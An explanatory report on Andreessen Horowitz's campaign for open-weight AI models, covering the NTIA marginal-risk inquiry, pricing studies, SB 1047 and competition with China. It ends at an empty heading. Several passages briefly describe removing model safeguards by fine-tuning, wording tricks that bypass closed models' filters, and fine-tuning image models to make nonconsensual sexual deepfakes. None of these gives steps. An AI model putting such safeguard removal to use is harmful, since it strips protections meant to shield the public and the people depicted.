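# Andreessen Horowitz's advocacy for open-source and open-weight AI models

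## What are open-weight models, and why does Andreessen Horowitz campaign for them?

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is an American venture capital firm that invests in young technology companies. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded it in 2009. Garfinkle (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz’s shiny, new $15 billion*, reported that the firm had raised over $15 billion that January. Since 2023 the firm has also campaigned for developers to be free to publish powerful AI models for anyone to download and modify, without government interference. Its critics in AI safety reply that nobody can recall a published model, and that people who want to misuse one can first remove its protections.

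### Weights, and degrees of openness

An AI model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output. A long list of numbers, called the model's weights, determines that output. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights using a huge number of examples. For a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, the examples contain trillions of tokens, or fragments of text. Training is the expensive part, but once it is over, the weights can be stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model.

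The developer of an open-weight model puts the files containing its weights up for download. Customers of a closed model don't get those files. They use the model through a website, or their software sends it requests through an API (application programming interface).

"Open source" is traditionally a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition for ordinary software, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a program. People can't learn much about an AI model from its weights alone, because the weights don't reveal what data went in or how the training ran. The Initiative's definition for AI therefore also requires code and information about the data. Very few well-known models meet it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a check of sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the definition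 requires.

Some releases are only partly open. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, release a model in stages, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though such restrictions are hard to enforce. A company can also publish a base model but withhold the weights of the customised version it sells.

The firm uses the word "open" loosely. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, the fullest statement of the firm's position, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) explain in a footnote that "open" covers "a wide spectrum" of approaches, some of which other people wouldn't call open source. The distinction matters because part of their case rests on the record of open-source software, where thousands of programmers can read the code and spot the bugs. Nobody can read a file of weights that way, so the software record applies only partly to open-weight models.

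### What changes when the weights are out

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, ran an inquiry into open weights. In its report, NTIA lists three consequences of releasing them.

The first is that anyone can customise the model. The main method is fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. A group whose language hardly featured in the original training data can fine-tune a model on its own texts. Other methods need no new data. Quantization, for example, stores the weights as less precise numbers, and pruning removes some of them. All this takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA expects the difference to grow. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, the measures that make it refuse harmful requests, and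 whoever does this can then share the altered model. People also get around the safeguards of closed models, either by finding wordings that bypass them or by using the fine-tuning that some developers offer through their APIs. NTIA still judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

Second, the developer can no longer control the model or see what people do with it. The developer can't withdraw access or block a user. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers post models, can take the files down, but people who already have them can share them by other routes. NTIA's example is Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Very large or heavily used models are a partial exception because they tend to run in commercial data centres, which legal takedown requests can target.

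Third, users can run the model on their own or rented machines without sending any data to the developer. This is useful to hospitals and banks, which handle confidential records. However, it also leaves the developer with no logs to check for misuse.

Each consequence is both a benefit and a drawback, and both result from the same technical fact. The firm and its critics mostly agree on the mechanics but disagree about the size of the harm and what to compare it with. NTIA assessed marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing weights adds beyond what closed models and existing technology, such as search engines, already pose. It also cautioned that the existence of one unsafe system doesn't make it wise to release another, a point people tend to omit when they quote the idea. On that basis, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open models without restricting them for the time being.

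### The firm's case, and who makes it

Six people make most of the firm's public case for open models. Andreessen and Horowitz are the founders. Martin Casado is a general partner who invests in AI and infrastructure. Anjney Midha was a general partner until recently and is now a venture partner. Jai Ramaswamy is the chief legal and policy officer, and Matt Perault is the head of AI policy. The first four are investors and argue mostly in essays, interviews and podcasts. Ramaswamy and Perault write the policy papers and sign government filings.

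Andreessen Horowitz argues that if the only good models are closed, startups have to rent them from a few large companies on those companies' terms. Free weights give startups something to build on, which makes it cheaper to enter the market and pushes prices down. The firm also argues that researchers and hobbyists will adapt open models in ways the developer never thought of and can check each other's results, that outsiders can probe the models for flaws, and that customers who run their own copies don't depend on a single supplier. It sees American influence at stake too, because developers around the world will build on open models whatever Washington does, and whoever supplies those models gets a say in the technology's norms and values. Ramaswamy and Perault think China is winning that contest. By their figure, 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones.

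The campaign seems to start with Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World", which he published on 6 June 2023. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, described it that day as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Open models were only one plank in it. Going by the summary in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, Andreessen wanted companies of every size to build AI without government interference, open-source AI to spread without barriers, and the West to stay ahead of China. It is probably the firm's first policy statement on open models, though an earlier podcast or post may have touched on the subject. Andreessen and Casado (2023), in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, took the essay to the firm's own podcast ten days later. The main statements after that were these:

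- August 2023: Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023), in *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, called a thriving open-source ecosystem "essential", as the firm began giving grants to people who work on open models.
- December 2023: Midha and Mensch (2023), in *Safety in Numbers*, discussed the case for keeping AI open. Arthur Mensch is a co-founder of Mistral.
- 2024: the firm filed comments with NTIA's inquiry.
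- August 2025: Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, went over marginal risk and presented open source as a business strategy as well as an ideology.
- October 2025: Midha told a conference in Riyadh that the state of open-source AI was "not looking great for the United States and its allies", as Fortune (2025) reported.
- April 2026: Horowitz argued on a podcast, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), that Chinese weights carry encoded values which will shape how devices everywhere treat subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Ramaswamy and Perault published their policy paper two weeks later.
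- July 2026: the firm signed a public letter in support of open-weight models. Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Ben Horowitz*, then discussed the growing push to restrict such models and the danger of a few labs dominating AI.

Andreessen Horowitz mentioned China from the start, but its 2023 posts focused on developers and their communities. By 2026, competition with China had become its main reason for urgency.

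### What the firm owns

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) acknowledges its financial interest in open-source AI. In a December 2025 federal filing, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), the firm calls itself "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers".

Mistral is the clearest case. a16z invested in its Series A, an early funding round, when the company was about seven months old. In the announcement, the firm wrote that "AI should be open" and praised the developers who were already fine-tuning and testing Mistral's models. It also listed "less restrictive filtering" among the models' merits. Bornstein and Radovanovic had likewise included "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the community projects they admired. A safety critic would call some of that the removal of safeguards, so the two camps can disagree about whether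 the same feature is a product improvement or a hazard.

In August 2024 the firm put seed money into Black Forest Labs, whose founders had co-created the Stable Diffusion image models. In *Investing in Black Forest Labs*, Midha, Mascorro and colleagues (2024) explained how such a company can give away its main product and still earn money. Black Forest Labs would publish its core models under permissive licences and charge for API access and for custom work for large customers.

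Thinking Machines, the startup of former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, is a less settled example. Andreessen Horowitz led its $2 billion seed round in 2025, according to Maginative's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B Seed Round*. The company had no product at the time. It released its first model, Inkling, with open weights in July 2026, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) includes a warning that later models may not be open. The final phase of Inkling's training used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This is somewhat at odds with the argument about American influence, although it fits the argument that open models help newcomers get started.

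The firm also has a large interest in closed models. In March 2026, OpenAI announced a $122 billion funding round at an $852 billion valuation and named a16z among the investors that had led the round with SoftBank (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's business depends on closed models, which it sells through ChatGPT and its API.

### The dispute over motives

Critics say that the firm's financial interests shape its policy views. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveyed eighteen of its investments for The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, and concluded that the lax rules the firm favours would benefit it financially. The firm did not respond to Johnston's request for comment. Johnston criticises the firm's overall stance on AI regulation, and most of the companies surveyed, such as gambling platforms and a seller of fake social media accounts, have little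 to do with open weights. One with a closer connection is a platform that hosts thousands of models for making deepfakes, most of them of identifiable women. People typically make such models by fine-tuning open image models.

Andreessen Horowitz would gain from open weights even if it had never invested in Mistral. Most of its startups build products on models they buy or borrow rather than training large ones themselves, so free models cut their costs. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) has a similar explanation for the July 2026 letter: the companies that signed it probably expect open models to increase demand for what they sell. The signatories also included Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

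The firm responds by accusing big companies of using regulation to limit competition. Andreessen said in 2023 that they were lobbying for burdensome rules to protect themselves from startups and, worse, "to try to protect them against open-source" (Fortune, 2023). *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) argues more generally that successful companies seek "regulatory capture", meaning a wall of regulation that an established company can afford and a startup can't. Ramaswamy applied this argument to open models in an opinion piece titled *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech*.

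The dispute became personal in March 2024, when Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, compared open-sourcing AI to open-sourcing the Manhattan Project, and Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source" (Fortune, 2024). The Peak's *The billionaires are fighting about AI again* pointed out that both investors had money at stake. Two years later, Andreessen's firm helped lead OpenAI's funding round. It has also become harder to describe the dispute as small companies against Big Tech, since Microsoft and Meta signed the same letter as the firm, while OpenAI and Anthropic, both much younger companies, argued that open models could be dangerous.

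Andreessen Horowitz's stake in OpenAI complicates the charge of self-interest. Cheap open models threaten OpenAI's market position and its investors' returns, so the firm is arguing against the interests of part of its own portfolio. It could be doing so out of conviction, or it could equally be comfortable doing so because it has invested in both sides. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the size of the firm's stake, so outsiders can't work out which side's success would benefit it more.

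Even if the firm does want cheap models for its startups and the closed labs do want rules that keep cheap rivals out, those motives don't affect whether a particular open model would help somebody build a biological weapon, or how far prices fall when weights are free. A policymaker who refused to hear interested parties would have to dismiss both sides' arguments, and would be no closer to knowing what to do.

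Motives are more useful for deciding what to check. An interested party can choose which true facts to present, and can pay for the research that supplies them. For instance, Ramaswamy and Perault cite a study which found that Chinese open models made up as much as 30% of AI usage in some weeks of 2025. Andreessen Horowitz produced that study with OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, and lists Midha as a member of OpenRouter's board. The number may well be right. Mozilla's figures for August 2026 also put Chinese open models near the top, but they aren't an independent check because they too come from OpenRouter's traffic.

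## What did the firm tell the US government in 2024, and what did the government conclude?

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of open weights and report back with recommendations. Nine months later, the department's NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz contributed to the inquiry and now cites its outcome in support of open models.

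Biden acknowledged in the order that open weights could greatly benefit innovation, but also warned of "substantial security risks". Ramaswamy and Perault recall "a real possibility" that the review would lead to restrictions.

The order covered "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Such tasks include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and automating cyberattacks. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

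### The firm's comment

NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, held two public events and received 332 replies from AI companies, civil rights groups, universities, trade associations and others. NTIA quotes the firm's comment twice in its endnotes, and the Open Source Initiative's summary of the comment adds a third point. The account below is based on these quotations and the summary.

The firm argued on page 11 of its comment that open models increase competition because they don't reserve AI for "gatekeeper companies with the most market power or resources", and so let in developers whom a closed system would have shut out. On page 20 it warned about "algorithmic monocultures", in which a large part of the economy relies on a few closed models. If somebody compromised one of those models, the damage could spread to everything built on it. The firm also argued that officials should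 be suspicious of generalised claims about risk, especially from companies that would like to avoid competition.

NTIA did not address the accusation about motives, but it did insist on specific claims. A broad range of commenters agreed with the firm on this. More than a dozen of those NTIA cites wanted it to judge open models by their marginal risk. They included Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which was worried about biological misuse.

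### How the marginal-risk test works

NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when the developer keeps them.
2. The risk is greater than the risk from other technology and from AI models that fall outside the order's definition.
3. Future open models would add to the risk that already published ones pose.

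The last condition is there because a restriction can only affect models that aren't out yet. NTIA applies the same conditions to benefits.

Sexual images of real people made without their consent, including images of children, show how the test works. Open models clearly make this abuse easier than closed ones do. An abuser needs only a set of pictures to fine-tune an open image model and can then make unlimited fakes, whereas the provider of a closed model can block such requests. Blocking sometimes fails, as it did with the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, which came from a closed model. Even so, NTIA concluded that open models had increased the risk compared with both closed models and older technology.

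The comparison with other AI models is more difficult. AI has certainly made the harm worse, because photo editing used to take skill and time, but the models responsible are small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model that people have used for this purpose, has 860 million parameters, well below NTIA's threshold of 10 billion. On a strict reading, the harm therefore fails the second condition. NTIA discussed it anyway, reasoning that small models indicate what larger ones will do.

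People who have already downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 will keep it whatever the government does about its successors. Later models would therefore add risk only through greater realism or convenience. NTIA expected the threat to grow, but it had no measurement of that added risk.

So a ban on large new models would do little to prevent the best-documented harm in NTIA's report. The test measures what a restriction could still achieve, which is a sensible question for a policymaker, but not how much harm open weights have done. It is also biased towards release, because a new model adds little risk once one of similar ability is out. Every release in a long series could therefore pass the test while the total risk keeps rising.

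NTIA recognised another weakness in the size limit. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the company's older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, but only the older model is large enough to meet the definition.

NTIA also acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a dangerous model has been published, because most research on what these models can do happens after developers release them.

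### What NTIA concluded, and how the firm retells it

NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring. It wrote that the evidence was not sufficient to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It rejected the third option because that would have left the government less able to understand or prepare for new risks.

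NTIA intended monitoring to be an active programme. Officials would collect evidence, including by auditing closed models, whose abilities tend to appear later in open ones. NTIA was willing to make some audits compulsory. Officials would then compare the evidence with thresholds and act where the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. They could restrict access to a class of models or control something else, such as dangerous materials. NTIA admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity to do much of this.

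An appendix illustrates how officials could decide whether to impose restrictions. They would track how much training a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the responsible agency should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the agency could choose not to act. NTIA offered this only as an example of the reasoning, but it gives some idea of what might have triggered a restriction.

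Ramaswamy and Perault give a more favourable account in their 2026 policy paper. They write that NTIA "rebutted and questioned claims about the risks" of open models, and that the evidence the agency received suggested the marginal risks were often speculative and smaller than Biden's order had implied. They report the recommendation correctly and later mention that it applied to the short term.

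Parts of NTIA's report support Ramaswamy and Perault's reading. NTIA judged in 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave people who wanted to make weapons more help than the internet did. It also doubted that the open models of the time made political deepfakes much worse, since closed models could produce them too. But Ramaswamy and Perault leave out NTIA's judgment that open models had already added to the risk from sexual images. More importantly, NTIA said it could not tell whether open models posed more marginal risks than benefits overall, so its report was far from a rebuttal.

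The firm could find stronger support for its position in a decision by another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. According to Ramaswamy and Perault, the bureau left open-weight models out of an export rule at the end of Biden's term because their economic and social benefits "currently outweigh the risks". NTIA had declined to judge whether the benefits outweighed the risks overall.

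### Do open weights increase competition?

NTIA puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $100 million, while copying a finished model costs very little. A few companies tend to dominate markets with this cost structure, because the successful ones can outspend everyone else on the next product.

NTIA agreed with the firm that free weights make it cheaper for startups to enter the market and leave them less dependent on one supplier. The owner of a closed model can cut off a startup that has become a competitor, and a product designed around one company's API may need rebuilding before it can use another's. A startup with its own copy of the weights can move them between cloud companies. NTIA therefore expected more competition among applications.

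NTIA expected much less change among the developers of the most advanced models, because free weights don't give a competitor the computers needed to train a successor. Meta was due to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the proposed National AI Research Resource, which would share computing power with American researchers, had a requested budget of $2.6 billion over six years. The firm disagrees with NTIA on this point. It claims, in a passage NTIA quotes, that open models increase competition in the development of foundation models. NTIA cites the passage to support a narrower point about competition in the products built on those models.

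NTIA also warned that open weights could make the market look competitive, with many products and brands, while the same few companies controlled most of the computing power and talent. A large company can also give a model away out of self-interest. If the model becomes the standard, outside developers improve it for free, and the company can sell licences or related services later. Microsoft backed Meta's open Llama 2 even though it might have reduced the value of OpenAI, Microsoft's own partner. A Microsoft spokesperson said a choice of models would help keep developers on the company's cloud.

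More recent data allow a partial check. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices and usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. The usage-weighted average price was $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed models. Nagle and Yue attribute much of the difference to competition between hosting companies. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, an open model. Only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5, and the five outlets for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 all charged the same price.

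This is good evidence for the firm's claim about prices, though it is less clear how much of the gap comes from competition. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Small models are also cheap to run regardless of how many companies host them.

The figures on market power look more like what NTIA expected. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. In one week of September 2025, DeepSeek had the highest revenue of any open developer, at 2.8% of Anthropic's.

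Still, NTIA may have underestimated how much open weights would help new developers build the most advanced models. By 2025, the best open models were catching up with closed ones within months, and Nagle and Yue think increased investment by Chinese labs explains much of the recent speed. NTIA had noted that leading Chinese labs were using Llama's architecture and training process to build models of similar ability. Openness did bring in new competitors, but many of them were the Chinese companies that the firm now wants America to beat.

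### Research and monoculture

It is easier to argue that open weights help research. People outside the big labs have used them to study how models learn from human feedback, make models run on cheaper hardware and develop benchmarks. Much of this work requires access to a model's internals, which APIs don't usually provide. But NTIA thought the net benefit might be limited. Many researchers lack computing power or data even when the weights are free, and developers of open models generally don't see the user feedback that helps developers of closed models improve them.

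Open models may also discourage investment in expensive research, because developers earn less when customers use free models instead of paying for closed ones. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* describes a related trade-off in which an open developer may learn from wider use of its model, but its rivals learn from the model too, and that can reduce investment. Little empirical work has examined which effect is larger, so neither the firm nor its critics can claim to know the overall effect on innovation.

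NTIA agreed with the firm that monoculture, or reliance on one or a few models, is risky, and that open weights may help by giving companies more models to choose from. But it said a sufficiently popular open model could also create a monoculture. That now seems a practical concern. Ramaswamy and Perault themselves report that Alibaba's Qwen family had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026 and become the most widely adopted open AI system in the world. A flaw in a popular Qwen model could carry over into thousands of products derived from it.

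Whether open or closed models are more resilient depends on what goes wrong. If a closed supplier has an outage or goes out of business, all its customers lose the model at once, while downloaded copies of an open model keep working. If researchers find a dangerous flaw, a closed supplier can fix it for everybody, but each user of an open model has to install the fix. Variety only helps if models fail in different ways, and some attacks work on several models. For example, NTIA mentions a method for bypassing the safeguards of Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

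### Where the $25 billion comes from

Ramaswamy and Perault write in their policy paper that switching from closed to open models would have cut average prices by over 70% in 2025 and saved consumers $25 billion. Both figures come from a simulation in Nagle and Yue's study.

For each week of summer 2025, they took every closed model on OpenRouter and looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. If they found one, they moved all the closed model's usage to it, and otherwise they left the usage where it was. For example, Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00. At those prices, a company that processed a billion tokens a month would pay $180 instead of $2,000.

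They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing between suitable open models. Spending fell by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%. To extend the result from OpenRouter to the whole market, they multiplied that median by an estimate of what customers worldwide would spend on models through APIs in 2025, $35.1 billion, and got $24.8 billion. Other assumptions gave results from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

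The arithmetic is fine, but the firm's summary leaves out several things a reader would need to know.

- **The switching was selective.** Only customers whose closed model had a cheaper and better open rival switched. MIT Sloan, in its own summary of the study, keeps this idea with the phrase "optimal reallocation".
- **"Better" means a higher benchmark score.** Customers may also care about reliability, security, the cost of switching or where a model comes from. Nagle and Yue say that their figure puts a value on such unmeasured factors, and that the customers aren't necessarily making a mistake.
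- **The data cover a small part of the market.** OpenRouter handles just under 1% of it by their estimate. They argue that its users are unusually willing to try open models, so the missed savings elsewhere are probably larger. That is plausible, but the data can't confirm it.
- **Nothing else changes.** In the simulation, closed developers don't cut their prices in response, and they carry on as before after losing most of their API revenue.

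Several of those involved also have a stake in the subject. Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, both invested in OpenRouter, and Menlo supplied the estimate of the market's size. Nagle works for both MIT and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. These interests don't seem to have inflated the headline number, since Menlo's estimate was the lowest of the three Nagle and Yue considered.

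Nagle and Yue name six open models that account for much of the pattern, and five are Chinese. This is a bigger problem for the firm, because many American customers would have had to switch to Chinese models to save the $25 billion. Ramaswamy and Perault warn about that dependence in the same paper.

In the same study, Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users of open models would have paid for the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. Across the whole market, the difference was between $350 million and $1.23 billion for the year. This is a better guide to what open models were actually saving people in 2025, and it is at most about a twentieth of the figure the firm uses. It probably understates the full value of open models, because it excludes fine-tuned models and any pressure that open models put on closed prices.

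Large price differences persisted into 2026. DevX's *Open Models Are Winning The Real AI Battle* compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, with an open model at $1.74 and $3.48. For a task with ten times as much input as output, the open model would be about 74% cheaper if both models used the same number of tokens and did the job equally well. A cheaper model can lose much of its price advantage if it needs several attempts or writes much longer answers.

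## Which restrictions does the firm oppose, and what does it want instead?

NTIA's advice against restricting open weights was only for the time being, and Ramaswamy and Perault want that restraint to last. In their April 2026 policy paper, they argue that developers who fear a later crackdown will build closed models instead, and that this fear probably slowed American work on open models after ChatGPT came out. Their main principle is that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of open models alone.

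Ramaswamy and Perault say open developers should not be liable for what other people do with their models. If someone uses an open model to commit fraud, they think the law should pursue the fraudster. Liability for commercial products is more complicated, because different organisations may train the model, run it, turn it into a service and sell a product based on it. Ramaswamy and Perault would usually hold the seller responsible, since the seller deals with the customers.

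### The rules it rejects

Ramaswamy and Perault oppose both outright bans and licensing, which lets a government block any release it hasn't approved. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a broad licensing regime after ChatGPT's release, but it did not pass.

The firm also warns about "bans in disguise", meaning rules that an open developer cannot obey. Its example is a law that requires developers to revoke a licence. A closed developer can cancel a customer's access, but an open-source licence is permanent by definition, so an open developer could comply only by not publishing. The example is weaker for the many open-weight models with custom licences, which can include grounds for termination. Even then, revoking the licence would not delete existing copies.

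Disclosure rules can cause a similar problem, because a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's model may not know what data went into it. Ramaswamy and Perault therefore want disclosure duties to fall on whoever did the pre-training, the long first phase of training. They also want export rules to keep their traditional exemption for open-source software, because a developer can't control which countries its published work reaches.

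Early versions of New York's RAISE Act applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A company that keeps its model closed can avoid such a law by refusing customers from New York, but someone who posts weights online can't keep New Yorkers from using them, and so might have to follow New York's rules from anywhere in the world. However, a state law that covered only local developers would miss most of the models the state's residents use.

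Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The final version focuses on large developers, who must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer of open models can publish a protocol as easily as a developer of closed ones, but it will probably hear about fewer incidents.

### What California's SB 1047 would have required

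Ramaswamy and Perault's main example of legislation that treats open models unfairly is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). They write that the bill threatened open developers by requiring "monitoring and control over downstream uses". Its final text is narrower than this description (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

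Until 2027, the bill would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A person who fine-tuned a covered model would have had a developer's duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. Most startups and hobbyists would therefore have had no developer duties.

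The bill targeted "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A harm didn't count if the model had only provided information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. That exclusion resembles part of the marginal-risk test, which Ramaswamy and Perault praise NTIA for using.

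The bill called both modified and unmodified copies of a covered model "derivatives". Some duties applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled, which left out copies that other people had downloaded, but other duties had no such limit.

| Duty in the final text | Did it extend to copies outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
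| Protect against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification | No |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes |
| Take reasonable care that harms can be attributed to the model | Yes, "to the extent reasonably possible" |
| Withhold the model if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Yes |

Ramaswamy and Perault object to the requirement for "administrative, technical, and physical" protections because open developers have little influence over what others do with their models. They don't mention that the final text required "reasonable" cybersecurity protections and limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by the developer". The shutdown duty had a similar limit at an earlier stage. A June 2024 analysis from the California State Assembly includes an assurance that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

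Ramaswamy and Perault's objection to the attribution duty is stronger. They quote Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, who compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. A developer could try to build an identifying mark into the outputs, but anyone with the weights could try to remove it. The bill asked only for what was reasonably possible, a qualification they omit.

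The duty to withhold a model was a bigger obstacle for open developers, and Ramaswamy and Perault don't discuss it. Developers would have had to test what people could do with a model after modifying it, and the bill counted removing safeguards as a modification. A closed developer could have relied on its filters and its ability to block users, while an open developer would have had to assume that somebody would remove the safeguards. The bill might therefore have allowed a developer to sell a model through an API but not to publish it.

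SB 1047 could have worked as a ban on openly releasing sufficiently dangerous models, which is roughly what the firm says about it. The bill's supporters could answer that this was its purpose. The bill would not have had this effect on models that remained safe enough without their safeguards.

The state could also have sought penalties for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that is up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones, before any damages. A developer that gives its weights away may have little income from the model to cover these costs.

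### Can rules on use do the whole job?

Punishing misuse works reasonably well when a company sells a faulty product, because the company can be found and has something to lose. It works less well against somebody who runs a modified model on a private computer, where the developer can't see it. The offender may live in a country that won't cooperate, or may work for that country's government.

Prosecutors also act after the harm is done. A fraud victim can sometimes get the money back, but no court can undo an attack that kills thousands of people. This is the main reason to want some duties to apply before a model is released.

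Ramaswamy and Perault accept that bad actors will "inevitably" misuse open tools, and they want enforcers to hold those people to account. They don't explain what should happen when enforcers can't find the people responsible. They could fairly reply that rules on development burden every developer because of a few criminals and require lawmakers to guess in advance which models will be dangerous.

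The firm's best objections concern things an open developer can't do after releasing the weights, such as tracking or recalling copies. Those objections don't apply to a requirement to test a model before release, when the developer still has full control of it. Such a rule could be costly or badly designed, but developers could comply with it.

### What it asks for

The firm wants governments to support open models as well as tolerate them. Ramaswamy and Perault ask policymakers to praise open source in public because they think developers will invest more if they expect the government to stay supportive. They also want federal agencies to consider open models on equal terms when buying AI. Agencies would avoid specifying a particular company's product, compare total costs instead of just initial prices, and make sure they could switch suppliers later.

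They propose that agencies publish more of their own AI tools and fund open projects directly. One precedent is Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which has given more than €24.6 million to over 60 open-source projects. Agencies that fund research could also require recipients to publish their non-sensitive data and results under open licences.

The most ambitious request is for a National AI Competitiveness Institute, which would give startups and researchers affordable computing power, data and testing tools. This would address the computing shortage that NTIA identified. Ramaswamy and Perault don't propose a budget for the institute, so its likely effect is hard to judge. They also point to state projects such as New York's Empire AI and California's CalCompute. SB 1047 included a plan for CalCompute, which they don't mention when they criticise the bill.

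### The China argument

Ramaswamy and Perault say these measures are urgent because China is winning the contest to supply the "default layer", the models that most other developers build on. They expect the supplier of that layer to shape the "infrastructure, incentives, and norms" of AI worldwide. For example, a model's treatment of political subjects can carry over into products whose makers never thought to check it. Developers also write tools for popular models, which makes those models harder to switch away from.

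Open weights limit this influence, though. Users can keep running a copy whatever its Chinese developer does, and they can fine-tune it to answer differently. The firm advertises the same freedoms to customers who worry about relying on OpenAI. But users who want the next version still depend on the developer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, warned that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. It added that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

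The firm's two statistics about Chinese models are less reliable than they appear. Ramaswamy and Perault claim that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, but they name no survey. The figure probably comes from their colleague Martin Casado. VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley’s Lunch* (2025) cites his comment to The Economist that up to 80% of the startups pitching to the firm used Chinese open models. That is one investor's impression of the startups that approach his firm, most of which are presumably American.

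The two versions also count different groups. Ramaswamy and Perault's 80% applies only to developers who already use open tools. If 30% of startups used open tools, for instance, 80% of that group would be 24% of all startups.

Download figures suggest a much closer contest. VC Cafe quotes the Financial Times on a study by MIT and Hugging Face, in which new Chinese open models accounted for 17% of downloads over a year and new American ones for 15.8%. Downloads are an imperfect measure, since a company can download a model once and use it millions of times.

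The other statistic, the 30% peak for Chinese open models, comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the firm's study with OpenRouter. It covers only usage through OpenRouter, a small part of the market, although Ramaswamy and Perault call it a share of "all AI usage". The share rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% at its peak, but averaged 13.0% over the year, compared with 13.7% for open models from the rest of the world.

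Newer data support the firm's view of the trend. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models made up more than half of OpenRouter's usage by mid-2026. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually keen on cheap models, so Chinese models' share of the wider market is probably lower. The House committees also found that American companies already use Chinese models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track.

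### The July 2026 debate over a ban

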